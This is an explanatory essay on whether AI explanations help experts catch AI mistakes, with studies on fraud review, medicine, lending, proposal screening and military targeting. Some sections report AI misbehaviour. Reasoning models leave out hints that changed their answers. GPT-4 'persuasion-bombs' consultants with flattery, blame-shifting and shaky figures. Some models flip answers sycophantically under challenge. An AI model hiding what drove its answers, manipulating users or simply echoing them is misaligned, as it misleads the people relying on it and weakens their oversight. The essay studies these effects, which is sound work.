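Approving a fraudulent $100 order costs the retailer $300, because it loses the goods, refunds the real cardholder, pays fees and may attract more fraud. The researchers divided the total loss by what the retailer would have earned from perfect decisions. They counted each legitimate order at four times its price to include future business.

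Each version of the task used 500 past orders. Analysts first saw only the order's details, then the details with the risk score, and finally the score with an explanation. The explanation listed the six facts that had affected the score most, in red if they pointed towards fraud and green if they pointed away from it. The researchers tested three feature attribution methods (SHAP, TreeInterpreter and LIME) and two sham explanations, one that named facts at random and one that named useless facts such as the seconds in the time of the order.

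| What analysts saw | Frauds caught | Legitimate orders blocked | Revenue lost | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order details only | 48.6% | 18.7% | 9.5% | 79 |
| Details and score | 49.3% | 12.0% | 8.9% | 51 |
| Score and SHAP | 38.4% | 10.6% | 9.7% | 67 |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 40.5% | 12.1% | 10.0% | 66 |
| Score and LIME | 38.7% | 8.0% | 11.6% | 58 |
| Score and random facts | 38.7% | 10.0% | 9.0% | 56 |
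| Score and useless facts | 29.9% | 9.5% | 9.7% | 62 |

The score alone made the analysts much faster, but adding explanations offset part of that gain. SHAP added about 16 seconds to each decision and TreeInterpreter about 14. None of the three methods changed the number of errors or the money lost by more than chance could explain.

The table also shows why accuracy can mislead. The score raised the analysts' accuracy from 76.6% to 82.2%, mostly because they blocked fewer legitimate orders. Suppose they review 100 orders of $100 each, 15 of them fraudulent. Blocking 12.0% of the legitimate orders instead of 18.7% saves about six sales and $460, or 1.3% of the $34,000 that the retailer could have earned. Approving two more fraudulent orders would cost $600, which is more than the amount saved.

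The analysts could tell real explanations from sham ones. They rated their information much lower when they were given random or useless facts instead of real explanations, but their decisions were about equally good. With real explanations, they said they were sure of their decision over ten percentage points more often than with the score alone, but their decisions were no better.

The analysts saw the versions one after another, starting with the order details and ending with the sham explanations. The share of orders they approved rose from 72% to 86% over that time. They may have become more lenient as they went along, regardless of which version they saw, and this could also explain why they caught fewer frauds in the later versions. Each version had only about 75 frauds, so the fall in the share caught, from 49% to 38%, amounts to about eight orders. The results therefore don't show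 that explanations made analysts miss fraud, but they give no sign that explanations helped them catch it.

They also don't show why the result changed from 2021. Amarasinghe and colleagues changed the share of frauds, the options and the measure at the same time. The new measure can't be the whole reason, because explanations produced no reliable gain in ordinary accuracy either. The researchers also didn't report separately how analysts handled orders that the system had scored badly. The analysts saw only orders that the system couldn't decide with enough confidence, and they received a score without a recommendation, so they often had no clear output to override.

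The choice of comparison matters as much as realism. Amarasinghe and colleagues point to a 2018 study by Lundberg and colleagues in which five anaesthetists predicted which surgical patients would run short of oxygen. They did better with an AI that gave SHAP explanations than with no AI. Lundberg and colleagues did not test the AI without explanations, so its predictions alone might have helped just as much.

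Explanations do not always slow experts down. The sonographers took about as long with explanations as without them, and physicians took less time with boxes than with typical X-rays. *Efficiency Pitfalls of Explainable AI in Clinical Diagnostic and Treatment Human-AI Workflows* (2026) examines the same issue among eye doctors, treating efficiency as an outcome alongside diagnostic accuracy and fit with the clinic's routine.

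### Reasons that people consider unfair

People can also dispute an AI's output because they object to the reason given for it, whether or not the output is wrong. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024) asked online participants to identify people's occupations from short biographies, with help from an AI that highlighted the words it had relied on. Participants overrode the AI more often when it highlighted gendered words, such as "she", than when it highlighted words about the person's work. But the highlighting did not help them tell right recommendations from wrong ones.

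That is understandable, because an AI that calls a woman a teacher partly because of the word "she" may still be right that she is a teacher. But the overrides tended to counter recommendations that matched a gender stereotype, so they could make the results fairer. When the highlighted words seemed relevant to the job, participants accepted more of the AI's stereotyped mistakes, so a biased model could go unnoticed if its explanations highlighted such words.

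Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, studied the same reaction with real loans. Online participants acted as loan officers for a private American lender and helped decide who would get loans of $10,000. They considered two unemployed borrowers, one rated low risk by the AI and the other high risk. Participants were more likely to override the AI's profit-maximising recommendation when an explanation showed that the AI penalised borrowers for being female or non-White. According to Altiorem's summary of the research, the share who moved towards treating the two borrowers equally rose by 7.4 percentage points, or 40.6%. That implies an increase from about 18% to about 26%, so most participants did not react this way.

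These overrides are hard to classify as correct or incorrect. If the AI was right that the borrower was less likely to repay, the lender could expect to lose money by ignoring its prediction. The participants objected to how the AI had reached that prediction. A bank that wants to avoid discrimination would value such objections, but they aren't evidence that explanations help people find inaccurate predictions.

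Explanations also help only people who choose to see them. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, about 80% of participants chose to see the AI's risk ratings, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation. Some participants received a fixed bonus of 50 cents, while others received a dollar if the loan was repaid. Altiorem reports that those whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely than the others to look at the ratings, but also 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanations.

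The difference between the two groups almost disappeared when Chan replaced the borrowers' race and sex with arbitrary details, so participants don't seem to have been avoiding extra reading. He interprets the avoidance as wilful ignorance: they preferred not to learn something that would make the profitable choice uncomfortable. When other people could fine participants who had accepted a biased recommendation, they imposed fines 51% higher on those who had chosen not to find out whether race and sex mattered.

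A loan officer stands to gain more than a dollar from her bonus, but she also has training, colleagues and legal duties that the participants lacked, so she might avoid explanations more or less often than they did. The experiment does show that making an explanation available is not enough when the person who should read it profits from not knowing what it says.

People may also fail to see when an explanation would be useful. In a second experiment, Chan removed the conflict between profit and fairness. Participants predicted whether a borrower would repay after the AI had labelled him high risk, possibly because he had been out of work for two years. They stated how much they would pay to learn whether the label was due to the employment gap, and then learned for free that he had spent those two years studying full-time for a professional certificate.

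This fact makes the explanation more valuable, much as knowing about the van does for the carpenter's loan officer. If the explanation shows that the gap caused the high-risk label, participants can discount the label, because they know the gap was harmless. If it shows another cause, the label may still be right. Yet the amount participants would pay for the explanation fell by 25.6% after they learned about the certificate. It rose, by 23.7%, only when the researcher guided them through the reasoning. They may have felt that once they knew why he had been out of work, they had nothing more to find out, although they still didn't know what the AI's rating was based on.

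Discrimination is also harder to spot when the model uses a stand-in for race or sex. In the loan experiment of *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), some participants saw each applicant's gender, while others saw the applicant's university, which was correlated with gender in the data. Some of the second group also learned how strongly each university correlated with gender. Without that information, a loan officer who reads that an applicant's university added ten points to the risk has no obvious reason to suspect that the model is treating women differently.

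### Whether a quick look is enough

Some of these results fit the idea that explanations help when people can check them at a glance, but only if it is clear what people can determine that quickly.

| Study | What a quick look can settle | Effect of the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Senoner and colleagues | Whether there is a visible defect at the marked spot | Better performance than with black-box advice |
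| Jabbour and colleagues | Whether the model looked at a relevant part of the image | Little or no protection from biased predictions |
| Johns Hopkins team | Whether the marked area looks abnormal | Better than a typical X-ray when the advice was right, no clear difference when it was wrong |
| Nicolson and colleagues | Whether parts of two images look alike | No reliable gain, and four of ten clinicians did worse |
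| Amarasinghe and colleagues | Which facts raised or lowered the score | No gain, and slower decisions with two of three methods |
| Schoeffer and colleagues | Whether the highlighted words are gendered | More overrides, but no better at telling right from wrong |
| Chan | Whether race or sex counted against a borrower | More overrides of the profit-maximising recommendation |

An inspector can confirm the AI's answer by looking at the marked spot and seeing a crack. But a hospital clinician who sees that the model relied on bones learns only that its reason was bad. She still has to work out why the patient can't breathe, which clinicians without AI got wrong 27% of the time. Similarly, participants who saw a gendered word had a good objection to the model's reason but no new evidence about the person's occupation.

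This distinction explains most of the results in the table, but the chest X-ray results fit it less well. The physicians in the Johns Hopkins experiment could examine the area inside the box, and most of them still accepted wrong advice. An X-ray may be more ambiguous than a circuit board. A shadow that an AI calls pneumonia can look like pneumonia to a doctor who has just read the word, especially if an experienced radiologist chose where to draw the box. The chest radiologists at Urbanside had much richer evidence to check a marked spot against.

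Senoner and colleagues' radiologists also worked with chest X-rays, and heat maps helped them. This is consistent with the Johns Hopkins result, because Senoner and colleagues compared heat maps with black-box advice, while the Johns Hopkins experiment compared two kinds of explanation. Boxes might have helped in both experiments. But since heat maps helped with chest X-rays, the nature of the image can't be the only thing that matters.

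Nobody has tested the idea directly on professionals. The studies differ in the task, the people, the quality of the AI and the comparison, and any of these differences could explain why heat maps worked in a factory and SHAP values didn't work in a fraud department. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* comes closest with its maze tasks, which varied the effort of checking but kept the type of task the same. In a comparable factory test, the same inspectors would use the same AI with either a heat map on the product or a list of the measurements behind the warning. Researchers would count separately how often the inspectors rejected false alarms and how often they found defects that the AI had missed.

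Some participants also had less relevant expertise than their job titles suggest. The hospital clinicians, optometrists, factory inspectors and fraud analysts were doing something close to their own work. The sonographers were practising clinicians, but nobody had trained them to estimate age by eye. Three-quarters of the physicians in the Johns Hopkins experiment were residents, who work as doctors while they train in a specialty. The people who acted as loan officers in Chan's experiment and those who read biographies were members of the public, so the fairness experiments provide the weakest evidence of how professionals behave.

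Explanations may affect experts and lay people differently. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* describes a 2026 experiment on skin disease by Xu and colleagues, who compared similar images, heat maps and written explanations. The paper's title refers to "divergent impacts" on clinicians and lay people. A bank therefore can't assume that its loan officers would override discriminatory recommendations, or avoid explanations, as often as Chan's participants did.

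## Written explanations from language models

A loan officer who doubts a list of SHAP values can only recheck the applicant's file. If a language model wrote the explanation, she can also type an objection and get an answer.

Suppose the bank replaces the carpenter's feature attribution with a paragraph of prose. The paragraph describes his fall in income as a sign of unstable trade and the loan as large for a business of that size, and concludes that he would struggle with the repayments if work slowed further. The officer types that the carpenter bought a van last year. A few seconds later she gets a second paragraph that incorporates her point about the van and gives other reasons for declining the loan.

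The officer can understand a written explanation without knowing what a SHAP value is, and the explanation can quote the line in the file that she ought to check. But people also treat good writing as a sign of good judgement. A colleague who writes a clear memo about the carpenter has usually read his file with care, whereas a language model can write an equally clear memo for a wrong recommendation. Khanna and colleagues assume this in their model of persuasion.

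### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

If a language model writes its reasons after giving its answer, the reasons can't have influenced the answer. A model can also write out its reasoning step by step before answering, which researchers call chain-of-thought reasoning. This reasoning can influence the answer, which makes it look more trustworthy, but the answer may still depend on something that isn't in the written reasoning.

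Researchers can test whether an explanation omits something that influenced the model's output by planting a hint. Suppose a bank's model recommends approving a borrower. Someone then adds a line to the file saying that the branch manager expects a refusal, and the model recommends declining. If nothing else has changed and the result is repeatable, the added line caused the change. A faithful explanation would mention the manager's expectation rather than discuss only income and debt.

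Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops Claude, ran this kind of test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave multiple-choice questions to two models that reason in writing, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1, with and without a hint towards a particular answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured it. When a hint changed the answer, Claude's written reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time on average, and R1's 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint also tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it.

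After an omission like this, the loan officer would check the borrower's income and debts, find both figures correct, and have no reason to suspect that a remark by her own manager had caused the refusal. If she disputed the refusal, she would argue about income rather than the remark.

The test finds only the influences that researchers plant. It doesn't show that the rest of the reasoning was false, and a model that disclosed every hint could still leave out an influence nobody had thought to test. Disclosure rates differed considerably between the two models tested, and newer models have since replaced both. A bank would therefore have to test the model it uses, which it could do by adding remarks with similar hints to old files.

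Another approach is to first work out which parts of the input mattered and then have a language model put that into words. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* develops a method like this, in which highlighted parts of the input guide the written explanation. Any faults in the highlighting can carry over into the explanation, and the language model can add others.

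Well-written explanations from language models may also not be very useful. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) used five tasks to test the usefulness of written explanations of a forecasting model's predictions. The explanations had already scored well for quality, but this did not reliably make them useful, and in some cases a reassuring explanation hid the forecasting model's failure. The judges were language models, so the result doesn't show how staff would react, but it is a reason to test such explanations with them.

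### Following the advice more often

In most experiments, written explanations led people to follow more of an AI's advice without making them better at judging it. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports a large experiment that varied how persuasive the explanations were. Participants relied somewhat more on the AI's predictions when they had a written explanation, but they were about as accurate as with predictions alone, regardless of how persuasive the explanation was. The paper also reports preliminary evidence that the most persuasive explanations made decisions worse.

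*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* shows more precisely how accuracy can rise without better judgement. The 240 participants had experience buying or assessing used cars, but none were dealers or professional appraisers. Each saw 16 German listings with photographs, specifications and an asking price, and decided whether the price was reasonable or too high. Three car experts had determined the right answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 advised participants correctly on 75% of the listings, and half of them also saw its written reasons.

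Participants with explanations followed right advice 74.6% of the time, against 69.9% for those without. Their correct overrides of wrong advice, as noted earlier, were slightly rarer (37.7% against 40.0%). Because right advice was three times as common as wrong advice, the net effect on accuracy was

0.75 × 4.7 − 0.25 × 2.3 = 3.5 − 0.6 = 2.9 percentage points.

Participants would have been right 75% of the time if they had followed every recommendation, but even the most accurate group was right only 66.9% of the time. Participants overrode the AI in 30.5% of all cases, and about two-thirds of those overrides rejected correct recommendations.

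In the same experiment, some participants saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications, as well as the overall recommendation. When the two verdicts agreed, these participants correctly overrode wrong advice 25.0% of the time, compared with 37.5% for those who saw just the overall recommendation. Agreement didn't make the AI more likely to be right, because the researchers had chosen the listings so that it was right equally often whether the verdicts agreed or not. Seeing the verdicts conflict didn't lead participants to catch more mistakes.

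Both verdicts came from the same model, so the second was not independent confirmation of the first. The same problem arises when a written rationale gives four reasons for declining the carpenter. The officer may feel that four separate things count against the carpenter, but the same model generated all four reasons from one file to support a single conclusion.

These participants judged cars for a small fixed payment, and nobody told them during the task which answers were right. The explanations also covered only photographs and specifications that participants could already see. An explanation that pointed an expert to new evidence might have a different effect.

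### Screening proposals at MIT Solve

MIT Solve, a programme that funds projects addressing social problems, provided a more realistic test. It runs annual competitions with up to $1 million in funding, and in the first round screeners decide which proposals are good enough to go forward. *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, an early version of the study by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, describes a field experiment with 228 screeners and 48 real proposals in the 2024 competition on health equity. The researchers counted 72 screeners as experts because they worked for MIT Solve, sponsored it or reviewed for it. The other 156 were volunteers from its wider community.

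One group of screeners worked without AI, a second saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or reject each proposal, and a third also saw a written rationale for the recommendation. The researchers treated the rationales as plausible accounts that fit the recommendations, not as descriptions of how GPT-4 works, and wanted to know how such accounts affect people.

#### Agreement and rejections

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) analyses 3,002 decisions from the experiment. Screeners with AI were 19% more likely to agree with its recommendations, especially when it recommended rejection. A secondhand account of the 2026 version of the study, *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* by the technology company Okoone, reports that screeners without AI still agreed with 54% of its recommendations, compared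 with roughly 75% in both groups with it. This gap of about 21 percentage points is close to the 2025 figure if the 19% also means percentage points.

If agreement was about 75% in both groups, rationales can't have greatly changed how much advice screeners followed overall, but they seem to have mattered for some kinds of advice. In the early version of the study, screeners with AI were 9 percentage points more likely to reject a proposal than those without it. Rationales made no clear difference when GPT-4 recommended passing a proposal or rejecting it on an objective criterion. But when it recommended rejection on a subjective criterion, screeners followed it 12 points more often with a rationale than without one.

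This pattern fits Fok and Weld's argument that explanations help when people can verify the answer. If the rationale is that a team has no working prototype, a screener can look for one in the application without relying on the rationale. If the rationale is that the idea isn't original enough, she has little to check it against except her own impression, which a well-argued paragraph can easily outweigh.

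The screeners' mouse movements suggest that some of them did investigate. Those who clicked more on GPT-4's objective reasons for rejection were more likely to override its recommendation, particularly when they were given a rationale, which may have provided something specific to check. But people who already doubt a recommendation will probably click more, so the doubt may have caused the clicks.

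The effects were similar for expert and volunteer screeners, so expertise didn't protect them. This is a weak test of expertise, because somebody can sponsor a competition without knowing much about health care. Expertise may matter more for diagnosing a rash than for judging whether an idea is original, since the effects on clinicians and laypeople diverged in Xu and colleagues' skin-disease experiment. *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (DHInsights, 2026) identifies the clinicians as primary care physicians and reports that explanations may do more harm than good in some situations.

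#### Promising proposals rejected

The 2025 and 2026 versions of the Solve study differ on whether the AI improved decisions. In 2025, Lane and colleagues reported that both groups with AI did better than screeners without it, but that screeners given rationales did no better than those given black-box advice. They also saw signs that rationales might lead screeners to reject unconventional proposals with high potential.

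*AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports that, in the 2026 version, the researchers conclude that black-box recommendations improved decisions but recommendations with rationales did not, even though screeners complied with the latter more. Screeners with rationales disproportionately followed advice to reject, which "substantially" increased the number of promising proposals they wrongly turned down. Screeners did at least as well without rationales in both versions, but the rationales appeared to cancel the benefit of the AI in 2026, rather than just adding nothing to it as in 2025.

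An invented example shows how following more advice can lead to worse decisions. Suppose an AI recommends rejecting 60 proposals, of which 40 are weak and 20 are good. Without rationales, screeners reject 30 of the weak proposals and 8 of the good ones. With rationales, they reject 35 weak proposals and 16 good ones. They now follow 51 recommendations instead of 38, so a manager who tracks agreement would think the system was working better. But they reject five more weak proposals and also eight more good ones, so their correct decisions fall from 42 to 39.

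The real loss could be greater, because a weak proposal that passes the first round gets another review, while a good one that a screener rejects is out of the competition. In fraud detection or quality control, a company may prefer its staff to be cautious, and Okoone reports that the researchers think written explanations could be useful there.

"Wrongly" here means in disagreement with a panel of four experts. Nobody knows which proposals would have improved people's health, so a screener who rejected something the panel liked may have been right. This limits what the study can show about the quality of decisions, but it doesn't affect the finding that rationales made rejections more persuasive.

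The 2025 version found that screeners agreed more when a rationale was persuasive and when it was consistent across the judging criteria. A consistent rationale resembles the agreeing verdicts in the used-car experiment because all of its parts come from the same model. The 2026 paper, as Wright quotes it, describes rationales as "substituting persuasive text for independent verification". After reading a sensible rationale, a screener may feel that she has already examined the proposal herself.

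### Consultants who challenged GPT-4

Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes a study by Randazzo, Kellogg and colleagues of what happened when consultants at Boston Consulting Group argued with GPT-4. The MIT Solve experiment did not focus on such arguments, although screeners could read GPT-4's reasons. The consultants used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and examined how GPT-4 responded when 72 consultants tried to validate its answers by asking for clarification, requesting justification or pointing out problems.

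Other descriptions of the research mention 244 consultants and 132 validation attempts. These figures would be consistent if the 72 were those among the 244 who tried to validate an answer, some more than once. They would then not be typical of everyone who used GPT-4 for the task, since people who question an answer probably doubt it more or have noticed more mistakes.

GPT-4 often defended its original recommendation, and did so more intensely as the consultants continued to object. It began by adding statistics and other information that supported the same conclusion. If a consultant persisted, the replies became more emotional, with apologies, flattery and promises to be transparent. After further objections, GPT-4 drew on a wider range of arguments while also trying to build rapport. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing", and sort the tactics into the three kinds of appeal in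 Aristotle's account of rhetoric:

- **Credibility:** GPT-4 displayed its calculations, apologised for errors while making them seem minor, or shifted the blame. One reply apologised for the confusion and then told the consultant that he or she had not provided any financial data.
- **Logic:** It compared the brands using precise-looking figures and reframed the analysis so that it still supported the original answer. Some of the figures were at risk of being contested or poorly supported.
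- **Emotion:** It repeated the consultants' own wording, praised their contributions and wrote about what "we" should do, as though they were partners.

Many of these responses would be reasonable from an adviser who was right. A human analyst whose correct recommendation was questioned would probably show her calculations and look for more evidence, and she might well be polite about it. The tactics alone therefore don't show that GPT-4 was misleading anybody. But Walsh reports that it also pushed wrong suggestions, and some of its behaviour would be unhelpful whether or not it was right. For example, when GPT-4 apologises and then repeats its conclusion, the consultant can't tell whether the objection had any merit.

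The conversations are also better evidence of what GPT-4 wrote than of how its replies affected the consultants. To measure that effect, researchers would need to compare consultants who argued with GPT-4 to similar consultants who checked the same answers another way. Randazzo believes some people are persuaded and others are worn down until they accept the output. Both seem plausible, but people who are persuaded need better evidence, while those who are worn down may already have it and need permission to stop arguing.

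GPT-4 dates from 2023 and is far behind current models, and developers have since changed how they train models. The study is therefore better evidence that this pattern can occur than that today's systems behave the same way. Lifshitz, one of the researchers, attributes the behaviour to systems designed for "adoption and stickiness", but it could also come from other effects of training, and the conversations alone aren't enough to tell which.

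The researchers' practical advice is more convincing than their account of the cause. They recommend that employees check facts outside the chat, and that companies use separate models to criticise the first model's output. The chest radiologists at Urbanside did the first of these when they returned to the scan after seeing an unexpected circle. If the loan officer asks the model whether the van explains the carpenter's fall in income, she gets more text from the source she was trying to check, whereas his tax return gives her evidence that the model didn't write.

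### Models that give way

A language model can also change its answer too easily when challenged. Laban and colleagues tested this in *Are You Sure?* (2023) by having language models answer classification questions and then challenging the answers, for example by asking whether the model was sure. The models changed their answers 46% of the time on average, and their accuracy fell by an average of 17% between the first answer and the last. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear.

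These models date from the time of GPT-4, and newer ones may be more or less likely to change their answers when challenged. The result is consistent with the study of consultants, because Laban and colleagues' questions had short answers that a model could easily reverse, while the consultants were challenging a long business analysis. GPT-4 sometimes yielded and resisted in the same conversation, telling consultants that their assessment was correct but keeping its own recommendation.

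A model that changes its answer when an expert objects is especially risky if the objection is wrong. Suppose the officer mistakenly believes that the carpenter has paid off an earlier loan. She tells the model so, and it replies that she is right and that he now looks like a good borrower. She may think she has checked her view against an independent opinion, but the model has only repeated her mistake. With a feature attribution, she would at least have had to look up the loan or decide to ignore it.

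Whether a model holds firm or gives way tells an expert something only if it gives way more often to right objections than to wrong ones. If r is the share of her objections that are right, a is how often the model gives way to right objections and b is how often it gives way to wrong ones, then

chance that she is right when the model gives way = r × a ÷ [r × a + (1 − r) × b].

Suppose that half of the officer's objections are right. The table compares three invented models.

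| Model | Gives way to right objections | Gives way to wrong objections | Chance she is right if it gives way | Chance she is right if it holds firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stubborn | 10% | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| Compliant | 90% | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| Responsive | 80% | 30% | 73% | 22% |

She learns nothing from arguing with the stubborn or the compliant model. The stubborn model will usually make her feel that she was wrong and the compliant one that she was right, but neither feeling has any basis. Only the responsive model gives her useful information, and she would still be wrong in about a quarter of the cases where it changed its answer.

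The officer can't tell from one conversation which of these models she has, because all three could produce the same polite paragraph about the van. The bank could find out by testing the model on old loans with known outcomes. Testers would object with equal confidence to right and wrong recommendations and count how often the model changed its answer. They would also need to vary their arguments, because a model might respond well to a specific fact but badly to a user who merely sounds certain.

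The model's reply can be useful if it contains something the expert can check, even when the model's firmness isn't useful. If the model responds to her objection by saying that the carpenter deducted only a fifth of the van's price last year, she can check his tax return. If the claim is true, the van explains much less of the fall in income than she thought, which is a better reason to reconsider than the model's refusal to change its mind.

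## Military users and AI targeting tools

A loan officer who doubts an AI's answer can open the applicant's tax return, but a military user often has no comparable record to check. Suppose a system recommends striking a building as a weapons store because an informant named it and lorries arrive there at night. The targeting officer, who checks proposed targets before a commander approves them, has six minutes to check this one. She isn't cleared to read the informant's report, so she can't find out whether it is a week old or five years old. If the strike goes ahead, her side may never enter the ruins, so she may never learn what the building contained.

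The deadline makes it hard to spend time checking, as it did for the breast radiologists at Urbanside. Secrecy is a problem more specific to explanations, because the screen may have to leave out the fact she most needs. If she never finds out the outcome, she can't learn from experience which recommendations to doubt, and no one else can easily measure whether she disputes the right ones.

### DARPA's Explainable AI programme

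The American military was an early sponsor of research on explanations. DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research, planned its Explainable Artificial Intelligence programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021. Gunning and Aha write in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Program* that it aimed to create AI systems that users can understand and appropriately trust. The programme worked on models that are easier to explain, ways of presenting explanations, and the psychology of effective explanations.

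The premise was that explanations would help users understand the system, and that users who understood it would know when to trust it. The second step is harder. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Gunning (2017) listed questions users might ask. Two are about a single output (why the system did this, and why it didn't do something else), while others are about when the system succeeds, when it fails and when the user can trust it. A feature attribution might show the targeting officer that the lorries counted for more than the informant, but she would need the system's record on many buildings to learn how often it mistakes a bakery for a weapons store.

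Teams of developers built explainable systems and tested them on people, often by comparing users who saw explanations with users who didn't. About 12,700 people took part, most of them online and unsupervised, so the programme tested its premise largely on the public.

Looking back in 2021, the programme's managers concluded that users preferred systems that explained their decisions, but that explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for people to need help. An explanation that took too much effort to interpret could make users perform worse. The managers found no single kind of explanation that suited every user and task.

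The programme's managers also concluded that explanations helped more when the AI was wrong. In the experiment with medical students, by contrast, explanations made wrong advice more harmful. Both findings could be right if the programme's tasks made mistakes easier to see, but the managers may also have been biased because they were judging work they had commissioned.

### Operators and pilots

Mercado and colleagues (2016) tested explanations in a task closer to military work. Participants directed several unmanned vehicles in simulated missions. For each mission, a software agent proposed two plans and ranked one first. One version of the screen showed only the basic plans, a second added the agent's reasoning, and a third added both its reasoning and its uncertainty. In each set of eight missions, the top-ranked plan was wrong three times because the agent lacked information that the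 participants had, such as the commander's intent.

Participants accepted more of the right plans and rejected more of the wrong ones as the screen showed more information. They also trusted the agent more, without taking longer to decide or having a heavier workload.

This is the result organisations hope for when they ask for explanations, and it probably helped that the agent's mistakes came from missing information that participants had. If the agent's reasoning showed that it had chosen a plan for its speed, and the commander had asked for stealth, participants could see the conflict at once. A targeting officer can spot such a conflict only if somebody has given her the information the system lacks. The agent was also wrong often enough to keep participants alert, whereas automation that is nearly always right tends to produce more automation bias.

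Fighter pilots have learned to work with a system that leaves no time for an explanation. The US Air Force began using the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on F-16s in 2014. When the system calculates that the aircraft is about to hit the ground, it takes control and flies the aircraft clear. Lyons and colleagues surveyed 142 Air Force fighter pilots and found that their trust in the system was related to their own characteristics, what they had learned about it and the situations in which they used it. A survey can't show which of these caused the trust.

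Still, pilots can judge this system by its results far more easily than a targeting officer can judge hers. A pilot notices immediately if the system pulls the aircraft up for no reason, and the whole squadron hears about it if the system saves a colleague who has lost consciousness. A targeting officer whose system is wrong about a building might see only that the strike hit it. Pilots' experience with their system may therefore help them accept it, as experience may have done at Zara.

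### Identifying aircraft

Military users have both relied too heavily on automation and wrongly rejected its output. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 in which failures of the Patriot missile's automated tracking and identification contributed to three deaths. The established practice was to default to the automated settings. In 1988, the crew of the warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected its output under extreme stress.

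To study such errors, Horowitz and Kahn ran an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to look at a picture of an aircraft and decide from the shape of its wings and tail whether it belonged to their own military or to an enemy. Some of these features were partly or fully hidden. Most participants then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing and training. The recommendations came without reasons, so the experiment tested whose advice people believe and cannot show whether explanations help.

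People with the least background in AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little background were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. They measured background by combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. Only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly, so the study provides little evidence about people who understand AI well.

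Participants were members of the public. Horowitz and Kahn defended this choice by arguing that there was no reason to expect military personnel to do the identification task differently. Their later study with Samotin casts some doubt on this. In 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had been to university.

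In practice rounds with clear pictures and no time limit, the cadets were right 77% of the time and the public 52%. There were only two possible answers, so the public did little better than chance.

The cadets were also less likely to change their answers after receiving advice (6.5% against 11.6%). The paper's descriptive statistics give higher rates for both groups, 14% and 23% respectively. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets were less prone to automation bias and had better calibrated trust in the AI. They suggest that military education and exposure to AI may be responsible, but acknowledge that they can't prove it.

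The practice results suggest a simpler explanation, which is that a cadet who recognises an aircraft has a good reason to keep her answer that someone who is guessing lacks. General distrust of AI doesn't seem to explain the difference, because the two groups had almost the same average score for trust in AI (0.61 for the cadets and 0.59 for the public). The surveys were also three years apart, and people became much more familiar with AI in that time.

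The experiment also favoured people who ignored advice. The researchers varied at random whether each recommendation was right, so only about half were. A cadet who ignored them all would have done no worse on average. With a system that is right 95% of the time, the same habit would lead her to reject much good advice, as the crew of the Vincennes did once.

Cadets switched almost twice as often when the adviser was supposedly well tested (8.5%) as when it was still in testing (4.6%), and it made little difference whether the adviser was an AI or a person. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as justified confidence. Relying more on better-tested systems is sensible in general, since they should make fewer mistakes, but in this experiment the well-tested adviser was no more likely to be right. The cadets were responding to a system's reputation, and a targeting officer can't use reputation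 to determine whether the system is wrong about a particular building.

### The Maven Smart System

American forces now use AI for targeting on a large scale. Palantir's Maven Smart System combines satellite images, intercepted signals and other data, helps users find and prioritise possible targets, and moves those targets through the steps towards a strike. In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson says the system uses more than 179 data feeds. She says it could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models, and 5,000 with them. The daily figures measure the system's capacity, not how many targets the military strikes.

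Manson also describes an army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the system at first but came round to it. He found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets appeared, with little insight into why the system had flagged them. By the usual measures, this is successful adoption without explanations, because he uses the system and his adherence is high. His story doesn't show that any of the targets he accepted were wrong. But his clicks would look the same whether he had learned that the system was usually right or had stopped checking.

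The pace leaves less room for looking. An opinion article in War on the Rocks takes the 1,000 strikes in 24 hours that many accounts of the Iran war mention and works out that this leaves about 86 seconds for each decision:

24 × 60 × 60 seconds ÷ 1,000 strikes = 86.4 seconds per strike.

That would be the time available if one person made every decision, working around the clock. But many people work at once, and planners choose some targets well before a war begins. The time available for each target therefore depends as much on the number of reviewers as on the number of targets. If 50 people each reviewed targets for ten hours a day, they would have 30,000 minutes in total, enough to spend 30 minutes on each of 1,000 targets but only six minutes on each of 5,000. Spending 30 minutes on each of the 5,000 would take 250 reviewers.

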